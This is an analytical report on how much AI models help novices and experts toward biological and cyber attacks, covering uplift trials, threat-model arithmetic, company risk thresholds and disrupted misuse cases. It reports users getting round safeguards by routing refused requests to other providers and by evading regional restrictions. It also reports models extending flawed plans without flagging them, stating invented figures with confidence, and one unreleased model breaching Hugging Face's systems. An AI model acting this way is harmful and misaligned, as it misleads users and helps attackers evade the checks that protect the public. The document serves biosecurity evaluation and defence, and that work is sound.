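Anthropic has run the most detailed trials with trained biologists. In 2025 and 2026, it gave people with PhD-level training 16 hours each to write a complete procedure for recreating a known virus. None had a background in biological weapons or biodefense. Graders marked the procedures against a 96-point list that included 18 critical points, and an error on any of those would make the whole procedure fail.

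Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group with only the internet. In a later trial, participants with Claude Mythos Preview reportedly earned about 64% of the points and the control group about 37%. The ratio was only 1.7, although participants with the newer model made fewer critical errors. Each trial had its own control group, and the second group had six people, so one or two unusually able members could have lowered the ratio.

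| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

No procedure would have worked. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical errors, and all but two had at least four.

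Scores can improve a lot while the chance of success barely changes. An average of 4.3 errors means that a typical procedure got 76% of the 18 critical points right. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be $0.76^{18}$, or about 0.7%. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had fallen below 1.8 errors, but at 1.8 only about 15% of procedures would be free of critical errors. For half of them to be error-free, the average would have to be about 0.7. Real errors probably cluster because some people are more careful than others, so a few people would succeed at a higher average error count than this calculation implies.

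The biologists also did no better than the model working alone. If training helps people ask a model good questions and correct its mistakes, a biologist using a model should do better than the model alone. However, the model had extra tools when it worked alone, and it did so in only five runs. Still, the result resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices often scored no higher than the models they were using.

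In a second, more open-ended trial with Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to devise a plan for a catastrophic biological attack. The graders judged that no plan both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. The model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in great detail without flagging its problems.

Anthropic's novice trials cannot show whether novices or experts gain more, because the two groups were given different tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a novice trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon, with either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that novices had done somewhat better with its model, but that even the best plan contained mistakes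 that would have made it fail. The plans experts wrote a year later had the same problem.

Giving novices and experts the same task would allow a direct comparison, but it would also teach more people about a dangerous subject. OpenAI limited its trial to 100 people partly for that reason, and it based each question on a different biological agent so that no participant's answers would together form a usable plan.

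### Specialists who used the same model

People with more relevant expertise got further with Mythos Preview. More than a dozen specialists in fields such as virology, immunology and biosecurity tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it. Most produced a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps, although closing them would still take substantial outside expertise.

These specialists judged their own plans, while outside graders judged the PhD biologists' plans, so the two sets of ratings are not directly comparable. Anthropic also assumes that experts can devise credible plans without AI. The specialists may therefore have succeeded because of what they already knew rather than because of the model's help.

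Their ratings of the model are closer to a measure of uplift. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring subjects. Only two biologists gave it a 3, meaning it was as useful as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The biologists said it could condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but that it often suggested complicated designs when simpler ones were more likely to work.

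Several of them independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. Of all the findings from these expert tests, this comes closest to supporting the teaching research. But one specialist warned that people may only think this because they can't recognise the model's errors outside their own field. Esvelt's biologists show how that could happen.

### Generalists against specialists

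In June 2026, Anthropic reported a direct comparison between plant disease specialists and other biologists on a defensive problem. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists, including two leading authorities on the problem, and three were microbiologists with no background in plant diseases. All six pairs used Claude Mythos 5.

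Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge, and calls the exercise its strongest sign that the model could replace rare expertise. But if the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two of six places by chance one time in five.

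The comparison also had no pairs working without the model. The specialists would probably have easily outperformed the generalists without it, but nobody tested this. Pairing every biologist with an expert user also removed one possible advantage of expertise, because the user could help a generalist who didn't know how to question the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a similar exercise with a different result. Two specialist pairs scored slightly higher than three generalist pairs, though the graders could not reliably tell their submissions apart. The best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing small technical problems, for instance that several of the proposed protections would interfere with one another, which the model had not mentioned.

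A third exercise, in November, used Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which a team of specialists wrote the highest-rated report. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Across the three exercises, generalists with a strong model came close to specialists with the same model, though specialists may have kept a small lead. With so few teams, the exercises could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

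The claims about time saved are less reliable. In June, graders estimated that the pairs' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In November, with a newer model but different problems, the estimate was 15 days. Such estimates depend heavily on the problem and on who makes them. Most participants, including seven of nine in September, also said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

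### Better questions

Chatbot users have to describe the problem first, which gives people who know the subject an advantage. The classroom experiments did not measure this advantage because researchers chose the examples.

OpenAI looked at ten responses from each group in its GPT-4 trial and noticed that the experts asked more detailed questions. The sample is small, but later tests are consistent with it. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that getting the best scientific work out of its models still took substantial scientific expertise, as well as skill with the models, and that performance fell quickly when users steered them badly. In September, a group of Anthropic's science fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers.

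A model that tends to go along with its user increases this advantage. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 usually extended whatever framing it was given and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Such a model adds detail to sound and hopeless ideas alike, so users who start with a sound idea benefit more.

This advantage could shrink quickly, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models have improved at handling poorly written prompts. The science fellows reported that Mythos 5.1 criticized weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, although other testers still found its answers too optimistic until they challenged it.

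### Spotting mistakes

The models' answers in these trials contained serious mistakes, unlike textbook examples. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 used equally confident wording for quantities it had looked up, estimated or invented. The only way to tell them apart was to recalculate them, which a trained chemist can do but a beginner usually cannot.

The most direct evidence that this matters comes from the tests of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. Some figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more. This fits the prediction that novices lose much of their advantage when the steps contain errors they can't see, though Anthropic does not report how often each group caught errors.

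A user who spots an error might also have to supply the correction, because Mythos 5 recovered poorly when people pointed out its errors. Experts also miss things, as some of the reverse engineers Basque and colleagues studied did. Biologists may have particular trouble with a claim that only an experiment could settle.

### One missing piece

Experts can also gain more from a chatbot because they have fewer gaps in their knowledge to fill. Suppose a plan requires five pieces of knowledge and fails if any one is missing or wrong. An expert knows four and a novice knows one. The chatbot supplies each missing piece correctly 60% of the time, and neither person can tell when it is wrong.

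| | Pieces known alone | Average correct pieces with the chatbot | Complete plan, chatbot right 60% of the time | Complete plan, chatbot right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 3.4 | 13% | 81% |
| Expert | 4 | 4.6 | 60% | 95% |

Neither person could complete the plan alone. Scoring one point for each correct piece would show a gain of 2.4 points for the novice and 0.6 for the expert, but counting only complete plans would show a far larger gain for the expert. If the expert could also recognise a wrong answer and ask once more, their chance of a complete plan would rise from 60% to 84%.

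This may explain two apparently contradictory findings. The biology specialists said Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, while Anthropic found in its chemistry tests that Mythos 5 performed better the more expertise the user had. The biology finding is about how much the model added, while the chemistry finding is about the quality of the finished work. Both patterns appear in the invented example.

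The last column shows why results from older models may not hold for newer ones. When the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the novice nearly catches up, because filling four gaps is then not much harder than filling one. GPT-4 in 2024 was probably nearer the first case. The evidence on current models is mixed, because they do very well on questions with known answers but still make critical errors in long procedures.

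### Are these experts in the relevant sense?

If experts did gain more in these trials, that would not refute the expertise reversal effect, which concerns people who already have a schema for the task. Most of the PhD biologists in Anthropic's trial had probably never written a procedure like the one it asked for, and the control group earned little more than a third of the points. Such people have a lot to learn from a correct solution.

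A proper test of the theory would give a virologist a procedure they have carried out many times. If the theory is right, a long explanation would add nothing and might waste time. Companies have little reason to run that test, because they want to know whether a model helps people do something they couldn't do before. The expert trials therefore concentrate on problems where, according to the teaching research, experts should behave most like beginners.

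Anthropic's chemistry trial shows why it is hard to label people as novices or experts. Seven PhD chemists had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic calls them non-experts because they did not specialise in chemical weapons, but OpenAI would have put people with the same level of training in its expert group. Participants said the model had made up for expertise they lacked, so despite their doctorates they seem to have benefited in the way novices would.

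Even specialists disagree widely about how useful these models are. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it 3 out of 4 and the third gave it 0, meaning it provided nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search. Anthropic reports a median rating of 2 from its biology experts, the same as for Mythos Preview five months earlier. Models had improved in between, so either the improvements did not matter to the experts or their expectations had risen.

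### No laboratory trial with experts

As of May 2026, nobody had published a controlled trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory, and none seems to have appeared since. Anthropic's graders could say that a procedure contained errors, but nobody tried to carry out the procedure. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot test experimentally whether its model's designs would work.

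Repeating Active Site's trial with experts would reveal little if it still measured completion. An experienced molecular biologist would probably finish most of those tasks without help, so AI could barely raise the success rate. Completion time would be a better measure. If biologists' times had a standard deviation of 40% of the average, a trial with about 130 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in the average.

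Such a trial could also test the expertise reversal effect if each biologist did one familiar procedure and one from a neighbouring field. The teaching research predicts that detailed instructions would save time only on the unfamiliar procedure. If AI saved as much time on both, the benefit would more likely come from something other than explanation, such as faster calculations or record-keeping.

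## Which attackers a threat model should put first

The people who gain most from AI are not necessarily the people it makes most dangerous. A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm, by what route, and what now stops them. It therefore has to cover more than uplift. For any group of attackers, a rough estimate of the harm AI adds is

$$\text{added harm} = N \times (p_{\text{AI}} - p_0) \times q \times h$$

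Here $N$ is the number of people who try. The chance of completing the steps that AI helps with is $p_{\text{AI}}$ with AI and $p_0$ without it. The chance of getting past every other obstacle is $q$, and $h$ is the average damage from a success. Uplift trials measure only $p_{\text{AI}} - p_0$.

### Counting attackers

In the earlier six-step example, AI raised a novice's chance of finishing from 1.6% to 11.8% and an expert's from 26% to 53%. If 1,000 novices and 20 experts try, AI adds about 102 successes among the novices and 5 among the experts, even though each expert's chance rises by more percentage points. The experts would account for more of the added harm only if each of their successes did more than about 19 times as much damage as a novice's.

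Suppose attackers also face a barrier that AI does not lower, such as obtaining restricted materials. If this barrier stops 99% of novices and half of the experts, AI adds about one novice success and three expert successes.

| | 1,000 novices | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without AI or the further barrier | 16 | 5 |
| Successes AI adds | 102 | 5 |
| Successes AI adds, with the further barrier | 1.0 | 2.7 |
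| The same, if AI raises everyone to 95% per step | 7.2 | 4.7 |

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking. If half of the experts get past the barrier, novices add more successes once more than about 2.6% of them get past it too, and nobody can estimate such a rate that precisely. In the last row, a stronger AI reverses the order again with the barrier unchanged, because most novices now complete all six steps and there are many more novices than experts.

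AI can also change how many people attempt an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the formula, in which AI can separately change the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. If AI convinced another 1,000 novices that an attack was possible, it would add about 220 novice successes in the second row instead of 102. The paper also multiplies the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which can be highest for models that anyone can download, since users can copy and retrain them and remove their safeguards.

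For computer crime, Anterola and colleagues can start from an estimate of worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They decline to give a figure for biology because deliberate biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can check estimates of attempts, success rates or casualties against real cases.

### Long chains and hard steps

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) uses a whole range of attackers instead of two groups. In their model, attackers' power (roughly, their skill and resources) follows a power law, so weak attackers vastly outnumber strong ones. The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. If an attack takes $n$ equally hard, independent steps, the share of successful attacks that comes from attackers with power $x$ is proportional to

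$$f(x)\,s(x)^n$$

where $f(x)$ is how common such attackers are and $s(x)$ is their chance at each step. When $n$ is large, the second term is tiny for weak attackers, so the likely perpetrator is powerful despite being rare. As $n$ falls, weaker attackers quickly overtake stronger ones. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds.

The invented example shows the same pattern when the further barrier is left out and the number of steps varies. Without AI, the 1,000 novices produce more successes than the 20 experts on tasks of up to eight steps, and the experts produce more on longer tasks. With AI, the novices produce more on tasks of up to 15 steps.

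*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same kind of chain to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. It judges that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps easier, which in effect shortens the chain. But a step is removed from the chain only when nearly everyone can do it. If novices' success rate on a step rises from 50% to 70%, the step still stops three in ten of them.

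Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that weak attackers would fail at one step, testing how a new organism would spread in the real world. He thinks nobody can calculate this, so an attacker would have to run tests that only a large, well-funded programme could manage. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, based on general reasoning rather than measurement. Even if he is right, his argument applies to new organisms, while the company thresholds for novices concern known weapons.

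A barrier is also weaker than it looks if there are several ways past it. Suppose an attacker can try three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating a stage with several routes as a single obstacle understates the risk.

### The case for planning for novices first

There are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill a great many people if they could. A country of 300 million would have about 300 such people. If 200,000 of its residents had biology doctorates, and they were as likely as anyone else to be among those 300, the group would probably include none of them.

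*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mostly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people and groups would be motivated to use it if it became widely available. If so, AI would be removing the main limit on successful attacks. The essay therefore favours measures that keep poorly resourced attackers from getting biological weapons, including screening DNA orders and improving AI safeguards.

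Lone novices are also hard to deter or detect. A government has to consider retaliation, and a professional scientist has colleagues who may notice something odd. Montague, who thinks the greatest danger comes from large programmes, points out that these leave a lot of evidence for intelligence agencies to find. That gives AI companies a reason to concentrate on the people intelligence agencies are likely to miss.

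A survey of more than 100 national security experts partly supports this position. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that they said AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Those are two very different kinds of attacker, so the answer doesn't settle which should come first.

The weakest assumption is that motive is unrelated to training. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. The FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If scientists are overrepresented among people who attempt such attacks, novices outnumber experts by less in that group than in the general population. But known cases may overstate the share of skilled attackers, because novices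 who failed at an early stage left little trace.

### The case for planning for experts first

Experts have fewer gaps to fill, so a model becomes dangerous sooner when they use it. In the earlier five-piece plan, the expert has one gap and reaches a 60% chance of a complete plan when the chatbot is right 60% of the time. The novice has four gaps and reaches the same chance only when the chatbot is right 88% of the time. A company that waited for novices to succeed in its trials would learn of the danger only after the model was already dangerous when used by experts.

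Experts may also do far more damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) links help for novices to more frequent attacks using known threats, and help for experts to new biological threats that could kill millions of people and for which society has few safeguards. That difference in damage could easily exceed the factor of 19 that would put experts first in the simplest version of the example.

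In an article quoted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-authored the 2020 model, say the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". They argue that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

Still, AI does not always make a dangerous group much more dangerous. A state can hire the specialists it lacks, and some experts could carry out an attack without a chatbot. In the example with the further barrier, experts account for nearly all the successes even without AI, with about 2.6 against 0.2 for novices. A government trying to prevent attacks should care about the total number of successes. An AI company deciding whether to release a model has more reason to look at what the model adds, which the trials with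 trained biologists have measured only for written plans.

### Planning for agents and physical barriers

If an AI agent can do the work itself, as in RAND's repeat of its hacking trial, the user's skill matters much less, and $p_{\text{AI}}$ becomes roughly the same for everyone. The ranking of attackers then depends on how many people try, what they could already do, the barriers that remain and the damage they intend.

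This gives planners a reason to strengthen $q$, the part that AI doesn't help with. A defence that halves every attacker's chance of success halves the harm, whichever group is larger. In computer security, such defences include fixing flaws quickly and monitoring for intruders. In biology, they include controls on materials, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines and treatments.

Few barriers affect everyone equally. A supplier that checks its customers will turn away a stranger more often than a laboratory worker who orders similar things every month. Controls on materials may reduce the total danger but leave experts responsible for a larger share of it. Early detection and treatments, however, work equally well whoever the attacker was.

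Physical barriers may not last either. Anterola and colleagues describe AI systems that guide people through laboratory work or connect to robots, and conclude that the barriers hold for now but are eroding. They recommend treating the protection as temporary and checking it regularly. Computer attacks face fewer physical barriers because an AI agent can often act on the target directly. For computer attacks on systems that nobody is actively defending, the first version of the example, in which novices add far more successes, may be the better guide.

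### What the current thresholds cover

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the novice level in biology and chemistry, called High, needs robust safeguards before release. If it reaches the next level, called Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, both levels describe what the model can do and don't mention the user's skill.

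OpenAI has since put a model, GPT-6 Astra, in the Critical cyber category for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The 2025 wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, after another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

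Anthropic has changed its expert threshold repeatedly. Its change log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that it added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. It assumes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so this threshold, like OpenAI's for novices, counts help that older models can already give.

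Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sorts attackers by resources instead of training. As Anterola and colleagues describe it, the lower threshold for weapons covers "low to medium resourced actors", and the company publishes no equivalent of the other companies' expert level.

| | Less capable attackers | More capable attackers | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Novices with a basic technical background, known threats | Experts with new threats, or full automation | What the model can do, at two levels |
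| Anthropic (July 2026) | People with a basic technical background, known weapons | Well-resourced teams, new weapons | No separate threshold |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Attackers with low to medium resources | No published equivalent | Enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

These categories leave out a lone postdoctoral researcher who wants to make a known weapon. This person has too much training to be OpenAI's novice, and OpenAI's expert level concerns new threats. Anthropic's lower threshold describes people with less training, and its upper one describes teams with more money. The gap matters more for testing than for safeguards. Safeguards against novices also hinder an expert who asks for the same thing, but a company could show that it had examined both levels without measuring how much its model helps such a researcher.

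Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), developers define their own risk tiers. The code sets no threshold for novices or experts, and its descriptions of weapons and cyber risks include both lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact. OpenAI keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its regulatory obligations.

Expected harm depends on the number of attempts as well as on how much the model helps with each one, but none of the companies' biology thresholds includes the number of people who might try. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes closest to accounting for both.

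### Real misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The computer attacks involved people at both ends of the skill range. A political activist, lone criminals and a suspected Russian espionage group each sustained campaigns against several victims. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It also believes investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is.

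Skilled attackers gained too. The espionage group set up agents that rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. In four cases involving conventional weapons, such as rockets and drones, users who already had the expertise and the hardware used Claude to build and refine the software. This fits the idea that experts benefit by filling a few gaps.

The five biology cases all involved working scientists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions.

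| What the users wanted | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the request, after which the platform's developer set up a way to send refused requests to other companies' models |
| Weeks of help with experiments on how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals | Limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system | Allowed it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
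| A collection of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not intervene |

These cases support part of the argument for putting experts first. Trained scientists want to use the models for sensitive work and go to considerable trouble to get access. In the first case, the operator returned within days after Anthropic banned the accounts. The two toxin cases also show the limits of safeguards built for novices. Anthropic designed its classifier, the software that screens requests and answers, to keep known weapons of mass destruction out of novices' reach, so it let most of the toxin work through.

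But the cases are not evidence of five weapons programmes. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz says the available information cannot establish whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. He says the efforts to avoid detection could reflect secrecy, or a wish for the best tools to advance the scientists' careers. The viruses were also existing public health threats, which researchers have ordinary reasons to study.

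The cases also don't show how much Claude helped. In the second case, Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. In the third, Claude drafted an application, which a virologist can do without AI. Nobody compared these scientists with similar ones who had no access to Claude.

Five published cases also provide almost no evidence of how many novices try, because Anthropic chose unusual and notable examples. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search started with research institutions, so it would find researchers regardless of how many novices were trying. A novice who openly asks for a weapon is likely to be refused and never become a case study, and a skilled user who hides their purpose may go unnoticed.

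### Should models give less detail?

If novices depend on explicit steps, companies could let models discuss the general science of a dangerous topic but withhold the procedure. Research on teaching suggests withholding it would hinder novices more than experts, because experts can fill in missing steps from their own knowledge.

The formula shows why shorter answers may still not be mainly a defence against novices. Suppose they reduce an AI-assisted novice's chance of success at each step from 70% to 60%, and an expert's from 90% to 88%. AI then adds 31 novice successes instead of 102, and four expert successes instead of five. But with the further barrier in place, the shorter answers prevent about 0.7 successes in each group. Because the barrier already stops most novices, a small effect on experts can matter as much as a large effect on novices.

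No trial on dangerous tasks has compared people given full answers with people given shortened answers from the same model, so the size of these effects is unknown. They seem likely to be modest, because many procedures are already online and a user who gets a short answer can ask another question. With an agent, the user may never read the steps, so shortening the explanation achieves nothing unless the agent also refuses to do the work.

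Withholding detail should matter more when a person needs a plan for their particular problem, which they cannot look up, or needs to find out why an attempt failed. A rule that removes numbered procedures but allows detailed troubleshooting could therefore leave the more valuable help available.

Leaving out steps would also hinder students, who are novices too and vastly outnumber attackers. If beginners learn best from full solutions, they lose the most when a model omits steps. Some omissions may do no harm, as with the mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, but nobody seems to have measured how biosecurity restrictions affect biology students' learning.

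Defenders would lose useful help as well. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that advanced AI can help expert teams identify threats earlier and develop countermeasures, and security staff often need to understand an attack to stop it. These losses depend on how much a company restricts. Refusing to give complete instructions for a known weapon affects few honest users, but Anthropic's recent models restrict a wide range of research questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, which will affect many more.

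### Checking who the user is

One way to reduce this downside is to give verified professionals answers that other users can't get. Anthropic's policy already allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users. After the toxin cases, the company concluded that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because classifiers cannot reliably detect a scientist's intent. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a similar proposal to give only legitimate scientists access to the biological datasets most open to misuse.

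Like the further barrier in the example, verification works best against novices, since most of them would fail the check and many experts would pass. The Army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would have had excellent credentials. Programmes for trusted users therefore also need to record what people do once they have access, and Anthropic wants companies to keep enough data to detect misuse.

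Checking users' affiliations would exclude some honest people, including independent researchers and scientists in countries where a company doesn't offer its service. An expert whom Gounder quotes anonymously thinks the five biology cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues get. Resellers can undermine the checks by passing on other people's requests, as happened in two of the five cases. A company also cannot check who is using a model that anyone can download.

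### Testing both groups in one trial

Ranking novices and experts in a threat model requires comparing how much each group gains from the same AI model on the same task. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial nearly provided this comparison, but it gave the two groups different versions of the model.

A better trial would use harmless stand-in tasks divided into stages. It would randomly assign both novices and experts to work with no AI, a model that gives short answers, or the same model with full explanations. Because experts vary widely, each person could do two matched tasks under different conditions, so that their own results could be compared. Measuring progress and time at each stage would also keep the trial to a manageable size.

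Planners could use results for each stage to see where AI helps and which barriers remain. Anterola and colleagues found that no biology exercise so far combines coverage of the whole process, a separate success rate for each stage, an explicit baseline and acceptance across companies.

Even a perfect trial could not show how many people will try or how much damage they will do. If 100 novices tried instead of 1,000, AI would add about 10 novice successes in the simplest version of the example, still twice as many as it would add among experts. With the further barrier, it would add 0.1 novice successes and 2.7 expert successes. Planners should therefore publish their ranking for a range of attacker numbers and barrier strengths, so that others can see which assumptions it depends on.
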